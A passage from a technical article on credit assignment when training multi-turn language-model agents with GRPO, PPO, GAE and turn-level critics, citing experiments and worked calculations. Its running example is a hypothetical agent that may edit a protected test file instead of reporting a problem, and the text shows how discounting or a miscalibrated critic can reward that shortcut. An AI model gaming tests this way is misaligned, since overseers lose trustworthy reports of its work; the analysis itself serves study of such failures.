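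Changing the decision itself has the opposite effect, because the expected gradient at turn 80 falls from 0.126 to about 0.006 once the agent reports 99% of the time. If the routine turns stay at 0.7 and 0.3, reaching a ratio of 1 then takes about 97,000 episodes at trajectory level and 97 with a perfect critic. Even the perfect critic needs 97 because only about one episode in 100 contains a forbidden edit to learn from. Removing the last few forbidden edits is therefore much harder than making them uncommon, and the noise from routine turns matters more at that stage.

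### The Diluted Doors experiments

Pernot and Retault tested the law in an artificial environment called Diluted Doors. In each episode, the agent makes four critical choices, each among four doors of which one is correct. The final reward is the fraction of these choices in which the agent picks the correct door. Each critical choice comes with $L$ routine turns, each a choice among four paths that lead to equivalent places. An episode therefore has $4(1+L)$ turns and a decision density of $1/(1+L)$. As $L$ goes from 0 to 50, the length grows from 4 turns to 204 and the density falls from 1 to 1/51. The policy is a transformer with about 30,000 parameters, initialized to choose almost uniformly.

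The first experiment measured the signal-to-noise ratio of the whole gradient before training. The turn-level estimator used exact values, which are easy to calculate for a uniform policy. Its ratio was 2.3 times that of the trajectory-level estimator at $\rho = 1$ and 17.4 times at $\rho = 1/51$. A power law fitted to all 51 densities had an exponent of −0.508 (95% confidence interval −0.512 to −0.505), close to the predicted −0.5. When Pernot and Retault added noise to the critic, the gap levelled off as the formula for imperfect critics predicts.

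In the second experiment they trained the policy until its average reward reached 0.9. The gap was much smaller:

| Decision density | Gap in signal-to-noise ratio before training | Training steps, trajectory level | Training steps, turn level | Ratio of steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.3 | 76–78 | 76–78 | 1.0 |
| 1/51 | 17.4 | 225 | 102 | 2.1 |

The last column averages the ratio over runs paired by random seed, so it differs slightly from the ratio of the step counts. The ratio of steps grew roughly as $\rho^{-0.19}$, and with eight seeds its 95% interval at the lowest density was 1.8 to 2.5.

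A 17-fold gap in signal-to-noise ratio does not necessarily mean training takes 17 times as many steps. Each trajectory-level step averaged 16 episodes, and the optimizer also averages gradients over recent steps. Once an averaged gradient is accurate enough, further accuracy speeds up training very little. *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training* (2018) studied this limit using a closely related quantity, the *gradient noise scale*, and found that it predicted the largest useful batch size in tasks that included Atari games and Dota. The noise scale also changed during training, so a measurement taken before the first step may not hold for a whole run.

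Details of the set-up also narrow the gap in training steps. During training, the turn-level estimator no longer had exact values, so it estimated each one by averaging eight fresh rollouts from that state. Both kinds of training run also used a reduced learning rate for their first 50 steps, which adds a similar delay to both step counts and pulls their ratio towards 1.

The step count doesn't include those fresh runs. At the lowest density, eight runs from each of 204 states amount to about 820 full episodes of extra sampling for every episode used in training. If each episode were a long software task, halving the number of steps would not justify that much extra sampling. The experiment measures how much good credit assignment helps when the sampling needed to get it is ignored, and a practical method has to get it with less sampling.

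Pernot and Retault did not test a language-model agent, and they acknowledge that nobody has measured decision density in one. The resampling test in *CARL*, which used a search agent, comes closest. If only the tenth of states with a reward standard deviation above 0.4 count as critical, that agent's decision density is about 0.1. If every state where resampling made a noticeable difference counts, the density could be almost 0.5. The factor $\rho^{-1/2}$ would then lie between 1.4 and 3.2, well below the 7.1 at the lowest density in Diluted Doors.

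### Is length itself the cause?

Many researchers attribute the difficulty to episode length. According to *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of agents for long tasks, a single final reward provides sparser and noisier supervision per step as episodes get longer. In *Milestone-Guided Policy Learning for Long-Horizon Language Agents* (2026), a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained with GRPO on the household tasks of ALFWorld succeeded on 76.7% of tasks that need at most four steps but only 53.5% of those that need more than seven.

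This drop alone is weak evidence about credit assignment, because a longer task offers more chances to fail. If errors are independent, an agent that finishes 76.7% of four-step tasks gets each step right about 93.6% of the time. At that per-step rate, it would finish about 55% of nine-step tasks, regardless of how well training assigned credit.

Pernot and Retault argue that decision density determines the gap, and that length matters only because longer episodes usually contain more routine turns. They infer that a critic is unlikely to be worth training when density is high, even in long episodes. Their experiments cannot separate the effects of density and length, because the number of doors was always four, so every added routine turn both lengthened the episode and lowered the density.

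In fact, a calculation for their environment favours length. Take a uniform policy with separate parameters for each turn. The trajectory-level estimator multiplies the scores of all turns by the same advantage, and these scores are equally large on average for doors and paths. The gap in signal-to-noise ratio comes out as

$$\sqrt{1.5\,T - 0.5},$$

and the number of doors cancels out of the formula. This gives 2.35 for 4 turns and 17.5 for 204 turns, against measured values of 2.30 and 17.41. If all 204 turns were doors, the density would be 1 and the gap would still be 17.5. The reason is that doors add noise to one another. A trajectory-level advantage rewards a wrong door when the agent happens to choose well at the others, so from the standpoint of one decision, other decisions can be as distracting as routine turns.

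The density of decisions does affect whether GRPO can learn from a reasonable number of episodes. Suppose that all 100 turns pose the same choice, the agent chooses correctly with probability 0.7 each time, one parameter governs every choice, and the reward is the fraction of correct choices. Each turn then adds signal as well as noise, and the trajectory-level signal-to-noise ratio is about 0.71 per episode, compared with 0.057 when only turn 80 matters. GRPO would therefore need about two episodes, instead of 311, to reach a ratio of 1. Pernot and Retault's advice to use GRPO when decisions are dense is reasonable here, even though a perfect critic's ratio would still be 16 times as high.

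The number of turns is also only a rough measure of noise. Li, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Optimal Token Baseline*, note that the summed score of an episode behaves like a random walk, so its variance grows with length. But by their approximation, a token contributes almost nothing when the model was nearly certain of it. A thousand turns with nearly forced actions can therefore add less noise than ten turns with open choices. The total randomness of the agent's other choices explains the dilution more accurately than the length of the episode does.

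In *From Outcomes to Actions*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) give GRPO's fixed baseline as another reason for trouble in long episodes. GRPO subtracts an estimate of the value at the start from the return at every turn, but the true value changes as the agent makes progress or mistakes. After a successful search, for example, an agent is much more likely to find the right answer. They grouped a search agent's states by identical observations and found that the gap between the baseline and the true value could grow as they allowed more turns. They argue that in extreme cases a fixed baseline can be worse than none. They also suggest that the variance of the return can grow exponentially with the number of turns, but this cannot happen with the 0-or-1 rewards they use, whose variance never exceeds 0.25.

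In the turn-80 example, the value moves from 0.62 to 0.8 or 0.2 after the decision, so GRPO subtracts the wrong baseline for the last 20 turns. This mismatch accounts for little of the noise. Using the correct value as the baseline at every turn, while still crediting each turn with the final reward, would reduce the variance only from 4.94 to 4.63. The perfect critic reduces it to 0.012 because it also replaces the final reward with the value just after each turn, which leaves out everything that happens later.

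## How do discounting and GAE carry a final reward back through hundreds of turns?

A learned critic makes errors, so PPO usually mixes the critic's predictions with the reward the agent received. Generalized advantage estimation (GAE), which Schulman and colleagues used to train simulated robots, controls the mixture with the discount factor $\gamma$ and the trace parameter $\lambda$.

### From one prediction error to GAE

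Let $\hat V(s)$ be the critic's estimate of the value of state $s$. After one step, the agent has received a reward $r_t$ and reached a new state, which the critic can also evaluate. The *prediction error* compares the two estimates:

$$\delta_t = r_t + \gamma \hat V(s_{t+1}) - \hat V(s_t).$$

The average of $\delta_t$ for a given action is the action's advantage, $Q - V$, if the critic is exact. Any error in the critic's value for $s_{t+1}$ carries over into the estimate.

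Waiting for more steps before consulting the critic reduces this problem. Adding up $k$ discounted prediction errors cancels all the critic's intermediate estimates and leaves

$$\hat A_t^{(k)} = \Big(\sum_{j=0}^{k-1} \gamma^j r_{t+j}\Big) + \gamma^k \hat V(s_{t+k}) - \hat V(s_t).$$

A larger $k$ relies more on observed rewards and less on the critic, but it also includes more of the luck in later steps. GAE averages the estimates for all $k$, with weights $1-\lambda$, $(1-\lambda)\lambda$, $(1-\lambda)\lambda^2$ and so on. The error $\delta_{t+l}$ appears in every estimate with $k > l$, and the weights of those estimates add up to $\lambda^l$. The average is therefore

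$$\hat A_t = \sum_{l \ge 0} (\gamma\lambda)^l\,\delta_{t+l} = \delta_t + \gamma\lambda\,\hat A_{t+1}.$$

The second form is how training code computes it, in one pass from the end of the episode to the start.

Suppose the hypothetical agent that must either report a problem or edit a protected test file at turn 80 has an exact critic, and $\gamma = 1$. If it reports the problem, the value rises from 0.62 to 0.8, so the prediction error at turn 80 is +0.18. The error at turn 100 is +0.2 if the episode succeeds and −0.8 if it fails. All other errors are zero. GAE therefore estimates the advantage at turn 80 as 0.18 plus $\lambda^{20}$ times the error at turn 100, and that later error is due to chance.

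### What λ does when the critic is wrong

At $\lambda = 0$ the advantage is $\delta_t$ alone, which has little noise but depends entirely on the critic. At $\lambda = 1$ it is the observed return minus $\hat V(s_t)$. The critic then serves only as a baseline, so its errors add noise but no bias. Between these limits, any error in the critic's estimates of later states biases the advantage.

The table shows how many episodes the turn-80 agent needs to reach a signal-to-noise ratio of 1. As before, 100 equally random choices share one parameter. The second critic has learned only the average success rate and predicts 0.62 until the episode ends.

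| Critic | $\lambda = 0$ | $\lambda = 0.9$ | $\lambda = 1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0.8 | 16 | 290 |
| Predicts 0.62 everywhere | No signal at any number | 1,100 | 311 |

With an exact critic, a lower $\lambda$ is always better here. With the uninformed critic, the only nonzero prediction error comes at turn 100. At $\lambda = 0$, turn 80 gets no credit. At $\lambda = 0.9$, it gets 12% of the credit it should, while the last few routine turns get nearly all of theirs, so training needs more than three times the 311 episodes that GRPO needs. Lowering $\lambda$ removes most of the direct link between turn 80 and the final reward, so the critic has to connect them by learning that the value is 0.8 after a report and 0.2 after an edit.

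A critic that consistently overrates the edit does more harm. Suppose it correctly predicts 0.62 before the choice but predicts 0.9 after an edit, when the true value is 0.2. At $\lambda = 0$, the edit's estimated advantage is $0.9 - 0.62 = +0.28$, although its true advantage is −0.42. At $\lambda = 0.9$, the average estimate is still about +0.19, and its sign becomes correct only when $\lambda$ exceeds about 0.955. Schulman and colleagues consider bias a worse problem than variance because it can lead training to a poor policy however many samples it uses.

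Schulman and colleagues trained their critic to predict the full observed return, which is equivalent to setting $\lambda = 1$ for the critic alone. The final reward then directly informs the value estimate at every step. If the critic learned only from its own prediction one step later, the reward's influence would spread back step by step over many updates. Schulman and colleagues also updated the policy before the critic, because a critic that had already memorised the new episodes would predict their rewards perfectly, leaving no prediction errors to train the policy on.

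### What γ does

Discounting changes the quantity being estimated, so it causes bias even with a perfect critic. With $\gamma = 0.99$ per turn, a reward at turn 100 is multiplied by $0.99^{20} \approx 0.82$ at turn 80, which shrinks the agent's advantages there from +0.18 and −0.42 to about +0.15 and −0.34. Discounting weakens the signal more for earlier decisions. At turn 1 the factor is only 0.37, and in a 300-turn episode it would be 0.05.

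Discounting can change which action is better when episodes differ in length, whereas with equal lengths it only changes how much each turn counts. Suppose a flawed scorer rewards reports and edits equally, with probability 0.8, but an edit ends the episode at once while a report takes 20 more turns. Without discounting, the two actions tie. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the edit is worth 0.8 and the report 0.65, so discounting creates a preference for the shortcut.

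Schulman and colleagues' rule of thumb is that discounting gives little weight to effects more than about $1/(1-\gamma)$ steps away, and GAE gives little weight to prediction errors more than $1/(1-\gamma\lambda)$ steps away. For a walking robot, they got the best results with $\gamma$ between 0.99 and 0.995 and $\lambda$ between 0.96 and 0.99. Even $\gamma = 0.995$ covers only about 200 steps, or two seconds of simulated time. This was enough because the robot received a reward for its forward speed at every step, whereas an agent rewarded only at the end has no earlier rewards to learn from.

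"High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation" reports that the best $\lambda$ was usually well below the best $\gamma$. When an action changes the expected final reward, an accurate critic's value estimate changes immediately, so a small $\lambda$ can down-weight later TD errors without losing much information.

### Counting in turns or in tokens

These settings have very different effects when applied per turn and per token. The table shows how much weight remains at the end of the 100-turn episode, with 300 tokens per turn. For token-level settings, the distance runs from the last token of the turn to the last token of the episode.

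| Setting | What the weight applies to | From turn 80 | From turn 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\gamma = 0.99$ per turn | Final reward | 0.82 | 0.37 |
| $\gamma = 0.99$, $\lambda = 0.9$ per turn | Last prediction error | 0.10 | 0.00001 |
| $\gamma = 0.999$ per token | Final reward | 0.0025 | $10^{-13}$ |

A token-level discount of 0.999 shrinks the final reward to about 0.25% of its value by turn 80, which is 6,000 tokens from the end. If $\lambda = 1$ and the critic predicts only the discounted average success rate, the shared-parameter example would need about 1.1 million episodes instead of 311, because almost all the weight would be on the last few turns, which are routine. Matching a discount of 0.99 per turn would require a $\gamma$ of about 0.99997 per token.

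Li and colleagues therefore argue that $\gamma$ and $\lambda$ must both stay at 1 in token-level PPO. They tuned their own turn-level method to $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\lambda = 0.9$. *VETTA* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026), which combines advantages from both levels, sets both parameters to 1 at token level and 0.95 at turn level.

Another solution is to make $\lambda$ depend on length. Hou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Single-Rollout Asynchronous Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, used

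$$\lambda = 1 - \frac{1}{1.5\,l}$$

for an episode of $l$ tokens. For 30,000 tokens this is about 0.99998. If $\gamma = 1$, turn 80 puts a weight of 0.88 on the last prediction error, and turn 1 still puts 0.52 on it. The second figure stays close to 0.5 however long the episode is. The critic still has work to do, but the formula prevents length alone from erasing the early turns.

### Different methods called PPO

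Papers on agents use "PPO" for at least three calculations. Chen and colleagues document two, both of which treat each token as a step. In the first, the code copies the episode's final reward to the end of every response and runs GAE separately inside each response. In the second, which they label PPO\*, the reward stays at the end of the episode and GAE runs across all the responses, skipping the observations between them. *GEM* (Liu, Sims and colleagues, 2025), which presents a collection of training environments for language agents, usually uses "PPO" for a third version that treats each whole response as one step.

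If $\gamma = \lambda = 1$ and the only reward is the final one, both token-level versions compute each token's advantage as the final reward minus the critic's prediction at that token. They differ if either parameter is below 1.

Copying the final reward to the end of every response puts each token within one response of it. With $\gamma = 0.999$ and 300-token responses, even the first token of a response keeps 74% of the reward, so the signal does not fade in early turns. However, each response's advantage also includes all the randomness of the rest of the episode. If the agent lists some files at turn 12, the advantage at the last token of that response is the final reward minus the critic's prediction, even though 88 turns remain. Running GAE across responses would instead compare the critic's value estimates before and after the listing. With an exact critic and a low $\lambda$, it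 would correctly give the listing almost no credit.

The choice may affect reported results considerably. On WebShop, a 7-billion-parameter model succeeded in 68.7% of tasks with the first version and 74.8% with the second. On ALFWorld, the better version depended on the model. For cleaning tasks, the second version raised a 1.5-billion-parameter model's success from 57.1% to 72.0%, but lowered the 7-billion-parameter model's from 92.5% to 77.4%. Chen and colleagues took the first version's figures from the paper on GiGPO, a critic-free method, and ran the second version themselves, so these gaps don't cleanly measure the difference between the versions. Still, a new method that beats "PPO" may have beaten only one of them.

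### Running GAE across responses at scale

Hou and colleagues use the second version in a method they call SAO, which trains on episodes of up to 300 turns and 128,000 tokens. At the last token of a response, the prediction error is

$$\delta = r + \gamma \hat V(\text{first token of next response}) - \hat V(\text{last token of this response}).$$

The tool's output receives no policy loss or value loss. Skipping it also keeps a long log file from adding thousands of steps between an action and its reward.

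Skipping removes the critic's unreliable predictions partway through text that the model did not write. Hou and colleagues say that it filters out the randomness of the environment, but this is only partly true. The critic evaluates the next response after reading the tool's output, so a lucky or unlucky output still changes the prediction error.

SAO samples one episode per task, whereas GRPO has to wait for the slowest episode in each group before it can use any of them. This delay matters when training and sampling run at the same time, because the policy keeps changing during it. Without a group to provide a baseline, SAO depends heavily on its critic. Hou and colleagues pretrain the critic, update it twice for every policy update and freeze its attention layers to keep it stable. *Li²SAO* (2026), a follow-up, focuses on the errors that GAE makes when the critic starts uncalibrated.

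The experiments used a 30-billion-parameter model. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software issues, the model solved 23.0% before training, 27.0% after GRPO with SAO's clipping rule, and 29.8% after SAO. On the AIME 2025 mathematics competition, where the model could run Python code, GRPO with the same clipping rule scored 93.5% and SAO scored 97.3%. We cannot attribute all of SAO's gains over GRPO to better credit assignment, because the training batches also differed. Each batch had 128 episodes, but SAO drew them from 128 tasks and GRPO from only 16, and SAO's episodes spent less time waiting.

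A more direct test replaced the critic with the average of the last eight rewards for each task. This version scored 79.8% on AIME 2025, slightly below the 80.4% the model scored before reinforcement learning. A single number per task was evidently a poor substitute for the critic in this set-up.

Hou and colleagues also compared token-level and turn-level GAE after 400 training steps:

| Unit of GAE | AIME 2025 | BeyondAIME |
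|---|---|---|
| Token | 89.8% | 66.8% |
| Turn, valued at its last token | 87.3% | 62.8% |
| Turn, valued at the average over its tokens | 85.8% | 60.5% |

They suggest that token-level training better captures the logical steps within a response. This is plausible for mathematics, where one response can contain both sound reasoning and a mistake that invalidates it. They did not report the same comparison on software tasks, where more of the important choices may lie between responses. But they have used SAO at a much larger scale than in their experiments, to train GLM-5.2, an open model with 750 billion parameters.

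### Discounting without a critic

Liu and colleagues tested turn-level discounting on its own. They trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model to guess a hidden number between 1 and 50. After each wrong guess, the agent learned whether the number was higher or lower. The best strategy is binary search, which halves the remaining range each time.

The training method was REINFORCE with *return batch normalization*. It computes the discounted return $G_t$ from each turn, subtracts the mean return over all turns in the batch and divides by the standard deviation:

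$$\hat A_t = \frac{G_t - \text{mean}(G)}{\text{std}(G)}.$$

Smaller values of $\gamma$ led to fewer turns. In Liu and colleagues' example for $\gamma = 0.999$, the agent repeated guesses and used all ten attempts without finding the number. With $\gamma = 0.9$, it learned binary search, and in the example shown it narrowed the range to the correct number after five guesses. Liu and colleagues give the optimum as $\log_2 50 \approx 5.6$ turns, which is slightly too high for an average because some guesses are right early. A perfect binary search over 50 numbers takes 4.86 guesses on average and never more than six.

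The returns explain the result. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a success on the sixth guess is worth 0.59 at the first turn, and a success on the tenth is worth 0.39. With $\gamma = 0.999$, the two are worth 0.995 and 0.991, so the agent gains almost nothing by finishing sooner. The experiment covers only one small model and one short game. A discount of 0.9 would not suit a much longer task, because over 100 turns, turn 80 would receive 12% of the final reward and turn 1 about 0.003%.

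Liu and colleagues regard this incentive for speed as incompatible with GRPO, which treats the whole interaction as a single action and so fixes $\gamma$ at 1. They note that other researchers limit the number of turns instead. But GRPO could reward speed if developers multiplied each final reward by $\gamma^T$, where $T$ is the number of turns, before comparing rewards within the group. GRPO would still give every turn in an episode the same advantage.

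Return batch normalization gives turns different advantages, but when the only reward is the final one, those advantages differ only by distance from the end. In a successful 100-turn episode with $\gamma = 0.99$, the returns at turns 79, 80 and 81 are 0.81, 0.82 and 0.83. The decision to report the problem at turn 80 therefore receives almost the same credit as the routine turns around it.

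## What does a critic that values whole turns add, and when does it fail?

Crediting the decision at turn 80 differently from the routine turns around it requires an estimate of how much that response changed the agent's chances of success. PPO gets this estimate from its critic, which usually predicts a value at every token. In Turn-PPO (Li et al.), the critic instead predicts one value per turn.

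### One value, one advantage and one clip per turn

The state at turn $n$ is the whole interaction so far, including the latest request or tool output, and the action is the model's entire response. The critic is a pretrained language model with an extra output layer that produces a number. Turn-PPO takes its prediction at the last token before the response begins. For an episode of $N$ turns, the critic minimizes

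$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\tfrac{1}{2}\big(\hat V(s_n) - G_n\big)^2,$$

where $G_n$ is the discounted return from turn $n$ onwards. GAE then runs over turns instead of tokens, and every token in a response gets the same advantage.

With an exact critic and $\lambda = 0$, all 300 tokens of an honest report at turn 80 get an advantage of +0.18. Most of these tokens had no effect on the choice to report honestly and only add noise, but there are at most 299 of them, compared with 29,999 under GRPO. An accurate token-level critic could also separate the reasoning that made a report likely from the command that completed it.

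Turn-PPO also changes the clipping. Instead of clipping each token's probability ratio separately, it multiplies the ratios of all the tokens in a response and clips the product:

$$w_n = \prod_{k} w_{n,k}.$$

When a turn's probability ratio is the product of its token ratios, small changes compound. If each of 300 tokens becomes 0.1% more probable, each token ratio is only 1.001, well below the upper clipping limit of 1.2, but their product is 1.35. If the advantage is positive, clipping then removes the whole response from the update. On Sokoban, the box-pushing puzzle, Turn-PPO clipped far more often than token-level PPO. Li and colleagues regard this as protection against unstable updates, but it also means that a report at turn 80 can be left out of the update because its wording has drifted. They mention a milder option, the geometric mean of the token ratios, which would be 1.001 in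 the 300-token example.

Turn-PPO costs no more to run than token-level PPO, because both models process the same text and only the loss differs.

### Does tool output confuse a token-level critic?

Li and colleagues argue that a token-level critic estimates values poorly because some transitions add a single token while others add a whole block of tool output. They expect the critic to learn an averaged value across these different transitions, which would make the advantages less accurate.

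This explanation fits Li and colleagues' own token-level baseline poorly. The kind of transition matters when a critic learns from its prediction at the next state. But they hold that token-level PPO needs $\gamma = \lambda = 1$, and with those settings standard PPO code trains the critic to predict the observed return at every token. A 5,000-token log file between two responses does not change that target. The token-level critic may still have a harder prediction task for a different reason, since it must also estimate the value of unfinished responses.

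*Multiscale Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) measured how a critic's predictions vary within an episode. In the median case, differences between turns accounted for about 90% of the variance, so one value per turn would keep most of what this critic distinguished. However, steps across turn boundaries accounted for only 9.2% of the total squared change between neighbouring predictions, and the rest occurred within turns. If turns averaged 300 tokens, a boundary step would still have about 30 times the squared change of a step within a turn. These figures do not measure whether the predictions were accurate.

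### Results on WebShop and Sokoban

Li and colleagues compared the methods on the simulated shop WebShop and on Sokoban, where an agent can make irreversible mistakes. The scores are average rewards, not success rates.

| Task | Model | GRPO | Token-level PPO | Turn-PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop | Qwen2.5-3B | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.75 |
| WebShop | Qwen3-1.7B, reasoning off | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.80 |
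| WebShop | Qwen3-1.7B, reasoning on | Crashed | 0.54 | 0.55 |
| Sokoban | Qwen2.5-3B | Crashed | 1.93 | 2.29 |
| Sokoban | Qwen2.5-7B | Crashed | 2.90 | 3.74 |

Turn-PPO has the best score in every setting. It beats token-level PPO by 0.36 and 0.84 on Sokoban, but by only 0.01 to 0.03 on WebShop. Turning off Qwen3's long reasoning raised its WebShop score by 0.25. The comparison gives one number per setting, with no range across repeated runs, so Turn-PPO's small lead on WebShop could be chance.

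Li and colleagues tried three ways to stop GRPO from crashing on WebShop with Qwen3's reasoning turned on. Removing the division by the standard deviation did not help, nor did removing the drift penalty. Using more questions with fewer attempts at each only delayed the crash. They attribute the crashes to the shared advantage and its high variance, which they think cause too much training on easy turns. Token-level PPO avoided the crashes with its ordinary clipping, so the critic may well have helped. But none of the three changes gave GRPO separate advantages for different turns, which would have tested their explanation directly.

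It is also hard to tell what causes the gap between the two versions of PPO, because they differ in the critic's predictions, the clipping, and the values of $\gamma$ and $\lambda$. The comparison leaves out two combinations that would help separate these causes: a turn-level critic with token-level clipping, and a token-level critic with turn-level clipping.

Clipping could account for part of the gain. *Stabilizing Off-Policy Training for Long-Horizon LLM Agent* (2025) traces collapses of token-level PPO in multi-turn search to batches sampled from a policy that had since changed too much. Its method, originally called ST-PPO and now SO-PPO, uses one probability ratio per turn and adds a normalization, triggered by clipping, that suppresses unreliable updates. The two changes made training considerably more stable than standard PPO. Turn-PPO's main runs used each batch for four successive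 updates, so the data was slightly out of date for the last three.

Li and colleagues tuned $\gamma$ to 0.99 and $\lambda$ to 0.9 on WebShop, where the agent must buy something within ten actions. In a ten-turn episode, the last prediction error still has a weight of 0.35 in the first turn's advantage estimate, so these settings rely much less on the critic than they would in a 100-turn episode.

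Li and colleagues also found that the critic needs a learning rate 5 to 10 times the policy's, or training can stall or diverge. They used $10^{-5}$ for the critic and $10^{-6}$ for the policy.

### A comparison with the same clipping

*ERA* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) better isolated the effect of the level at which the critic estimates values. The study trained a 3-billion-parameter vision-language model on two sets of simulated tasks. EB-ALFRED tests household planning over up to 30 turns, and EB-Manipulation tests control of a robot arm over up to 15. The study compared ERA's turn-level method, which predicts one value per turn but still clips each token separately, with token-level GAE and with a two-level scheme that estimates values for both turns and tokens.

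The table shows success rates. The unseen tasks come from two of the five categories in each set, which were absent from training.

| Method | EB-ALFRED, all | EB-ALFRED, unseen | EB-Manipulation, all | EB-Manipulation, unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 56.0% | 47.0% | 40.0% | 32.3% |
| Token-level GAE | 58.8% | 48.0% | 40.0% | 35.4% |
| Two-level GAE | 60.4% | 50.0% | 42.1% | 37.5% |
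| Turn-level GAE | 65.2% | 60.0% | 48.3% | 43.8% |

In *ERA*, turn-level GAE beats token-level GAE on EB-Manipulation by about eight points, both overall and on unseen tasks. The appendix reports two different figures for the turn-level result, 48.3% in a table and 43.9% in the text. The table has the correct overall result, since the five category scores average 48.3%. The figure in the text is probably the average for the unseen tasks, which is 43.8%.

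On EB-ALFRED, the lead is 12 points on unseen tasks and less than three on the categories used for training. The unseen set contains only 100 tasks, so if the two methods' results were independent, sampling error alone would give the 12-point lead a standard error of about seven points.

Token-level GAE may also have done badly because of its discount settings. ERA used $\gamma = \lambda = 0.99$ per turn, and Chen, Zhao and colleagues trained all versions under identical settings. If those settings included $\gamma$ and $\lambda$, the token-level version applied both at every token. The weight of a prediction error would then fall to 4% over a 160-token response, which is about the average length in the household data used to prepare the model. ERA's agents also received rewards for subgoals and penalties for invalid actions, so the critic did not have to assign credit from a final score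 alone.

### A critic that starts out wrong

A poorly initialized critic can ruin training before the critic has learned anything about the task. Yuan, Yue and colleagues (2025) studied this in *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?*, on math problems that a model answers in one long response, without tools. Developers often initialize the critic from a reward model, since both read text and output a score. But the reward model has learned to score only finished responses, and the earlier a response is cut off, the lower it scores it. Used as a critic, it therefore predicts higher values as the text gets longer, even if the reasoning makes no progress.

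Each rise in the critic's value estimate counts as a positive prediction error. Yuan and colleagues found that the advantages of early tokens had the largest upward bias. The model's responses then became much shorter and its accuracy fell. The final reward did not depend on length, so they concluded that the advantages were responsible.

Their remedy is to freeze the policy, let it generate responses, and train the critic on the observed returns before reinforcement learning starts. The critic's error fell quickly at first and then more slowly. Yuan and colleagues think the critic first learns to match the range of the rewards, and then learns which tokens are better than others. After 100 steps of reinforcement learning, the policy scored 20.6% on AIME problems with a critic pretrained for 50 steps, 30.1% with one pretrained for 100 steps, and 25.1% with one pretrained for 150 steps. Yuan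 and colleagues suspect that the longest pretraining caused overfitting.

The second part of their method, VC-PPO, sets $\lambda = 1$ for the critic and a lower $\lambda$ for the policy. Schulman and colleagues had already trained the critic for their robots on full returns. Using full returns matters more with long responses, because at $\lambda = 0.95$ per token, a final reward has a weight of only 0.006 for a token 100 positions earlier. *VAPO* (2025), a follow-up from the same company, ByteDance, kept both parts and added several others. Both projects used a 32-billion-parameter model, but their settings differed, so the columns are not comparable with each other.

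| AIME score | VC-PPO | VAPO |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PPO | 5.6 | 5 |
| Without critic pretraining | Not reported | 11 |
| Without separate $\lambda$ for the critic | 29.4 | 33 |
| Full method | 41.9 | 60 |
| Critic-free comparison | 35.8 (GRPO) | 50 (DAPO) |

In both projects, PPO outperformed the critic-free method when its critic was well prepared and did far worse when it was not. Some of VAPO's gain came from changes unrelated to the critic. For example, removing its higher upper clipping limit lowered its score by 14 points.

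The 29.4 for VC-PPO may be mislabeled. Three of that run's four benchmark scores are identical to those of a run with $\lambda = 1$ for both models. If they are the same run, the result shows the harm from noisy advantages for the policy, not from a reward that fades before it reaches the critic.

VAPO also introduced the length-dependent $\lambda$ that Hou and colleagues later used for agents, but set the constant in its formula to 0.05, where they used 1.5. At the first token of a long response, the last prediction error therefore has a weight of about two billionths in VAPO, compared with 0.51 in Hou and colleagues' version. VAPO relies almost entirely on the critic to carry credit back to early tokens, which helps to explain why a poorly initialized critic was so damaging.

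Agents have the same problem. *Darwin Mobile Agent* (2026) reports that a randomly initialized critic made the policy collapse immediately unless the critic had a warm-up phase. Initializing the critic to predict a constant 0.1 also prevented the collapse, and learning was faster because the policy could start training at once. A constant prediction contains no information about the task, but it also creates no false differences between turns.

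The same experiments compared two ways to value the unfinished state when an agent runs out of turns. GAE would normally use the critic's prediction, but setting the value to zero led to faster learning and a higher success rate. A value of zero treats running out of turns as failure, which is often accurate but would penalize an agent that was close to finishing.

### Bias, cost and too little data

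Pernot and Retault assume in their formula for imperfect critics that the critic's errors do not bias the gradient. Yuan and colleagues claim that any value function can be used in GAE without biasing the gradient. Their derivation shows that the prediction for the current state cancels. But when $\lambda$ is below 1, the predictions for later states remain, and those depend on the action. The claim therefore holds only if $\lambda = 1$ or the later predictions are accurate enough.

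Language-model agents also provide little data for correcting a critic. *ProAct* (2026) argues that because they play through far fewer episodes than the small networks of earlier reinforcement learning, the critic's estimates have high variance and often destabilize training. Predicting a value at every token does not solve this. A 30,000-token episode gives a token-level critic 30,000 training targets, but if the only reward comes at the end, they all repeat the same result.

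The number of different tasks in a batch also matters. Li and colleagues got their best PPO results with one attempt per question, which they attribute to the critic generalizing better from varied problems. VAPO, however, gained five points from using 16 attempts per question. The two findings may be compatible, because with 16 attempts per question, the 32-episode batches in Li and colleagues' test contained only two questions, while VAPO's contained 512. Li and colleagues also used 16 attempts per puzzle in their main Sokoban runs with PPO, although they recommend one.

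Preparing a critic takes time as well as memory. VAPO trained its critic alone for 50 steps, and ERA did so for three iterations, compared with 15 in its whole run on EB-ALFRED. VETTA, the two-level method of Chen, Yang and colleagues, uses a critic with fewer layers than the policy to reduce the resources needed to run the critic.

### When the critic has rarely seen the choice

Decisions like the one at turn 80 may be too rare for a critic to learn. Suppose 1% of tasks force the invented agent to choose between reporting a problem and editing the protected test file, and each update uses 256 episodes, as in Turn-PPO's WebShop runs. If the agent edits the file in 30% of these cases, the critic gets fewer than one example of an edit per update on average. Estimating the success rate after an edit with a standard error of 0.1 would take about 16 examples, which would require 21 updates. Once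 the agent reports the problem in 99% of these cases, collecting 16 examples would take 625 updates, while Turn-PPO's runs lasted only 100 or 200.

The critic therefore has to generalize from more common situations, which could mislead it. In ordinary coding tasks, an attempt usually succeeds when the tests pass and fails when they don't. A critic trained mostly on such tasks might predict 0.9 instead of the true value of 0.2 after the forbidden edit, because the tests now pass, and 0.1 instead of 0.8 after an honest report, because one test still fails.

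In the earlier example, the overrated edit got an average advantage of +0.19 at $\lambda = 0.9$. With the same settings, the underrated report now gets −0.43, so training would teach the agent to edit the file. GRPO, by contrast, would favour reporting on average in the same episodes.

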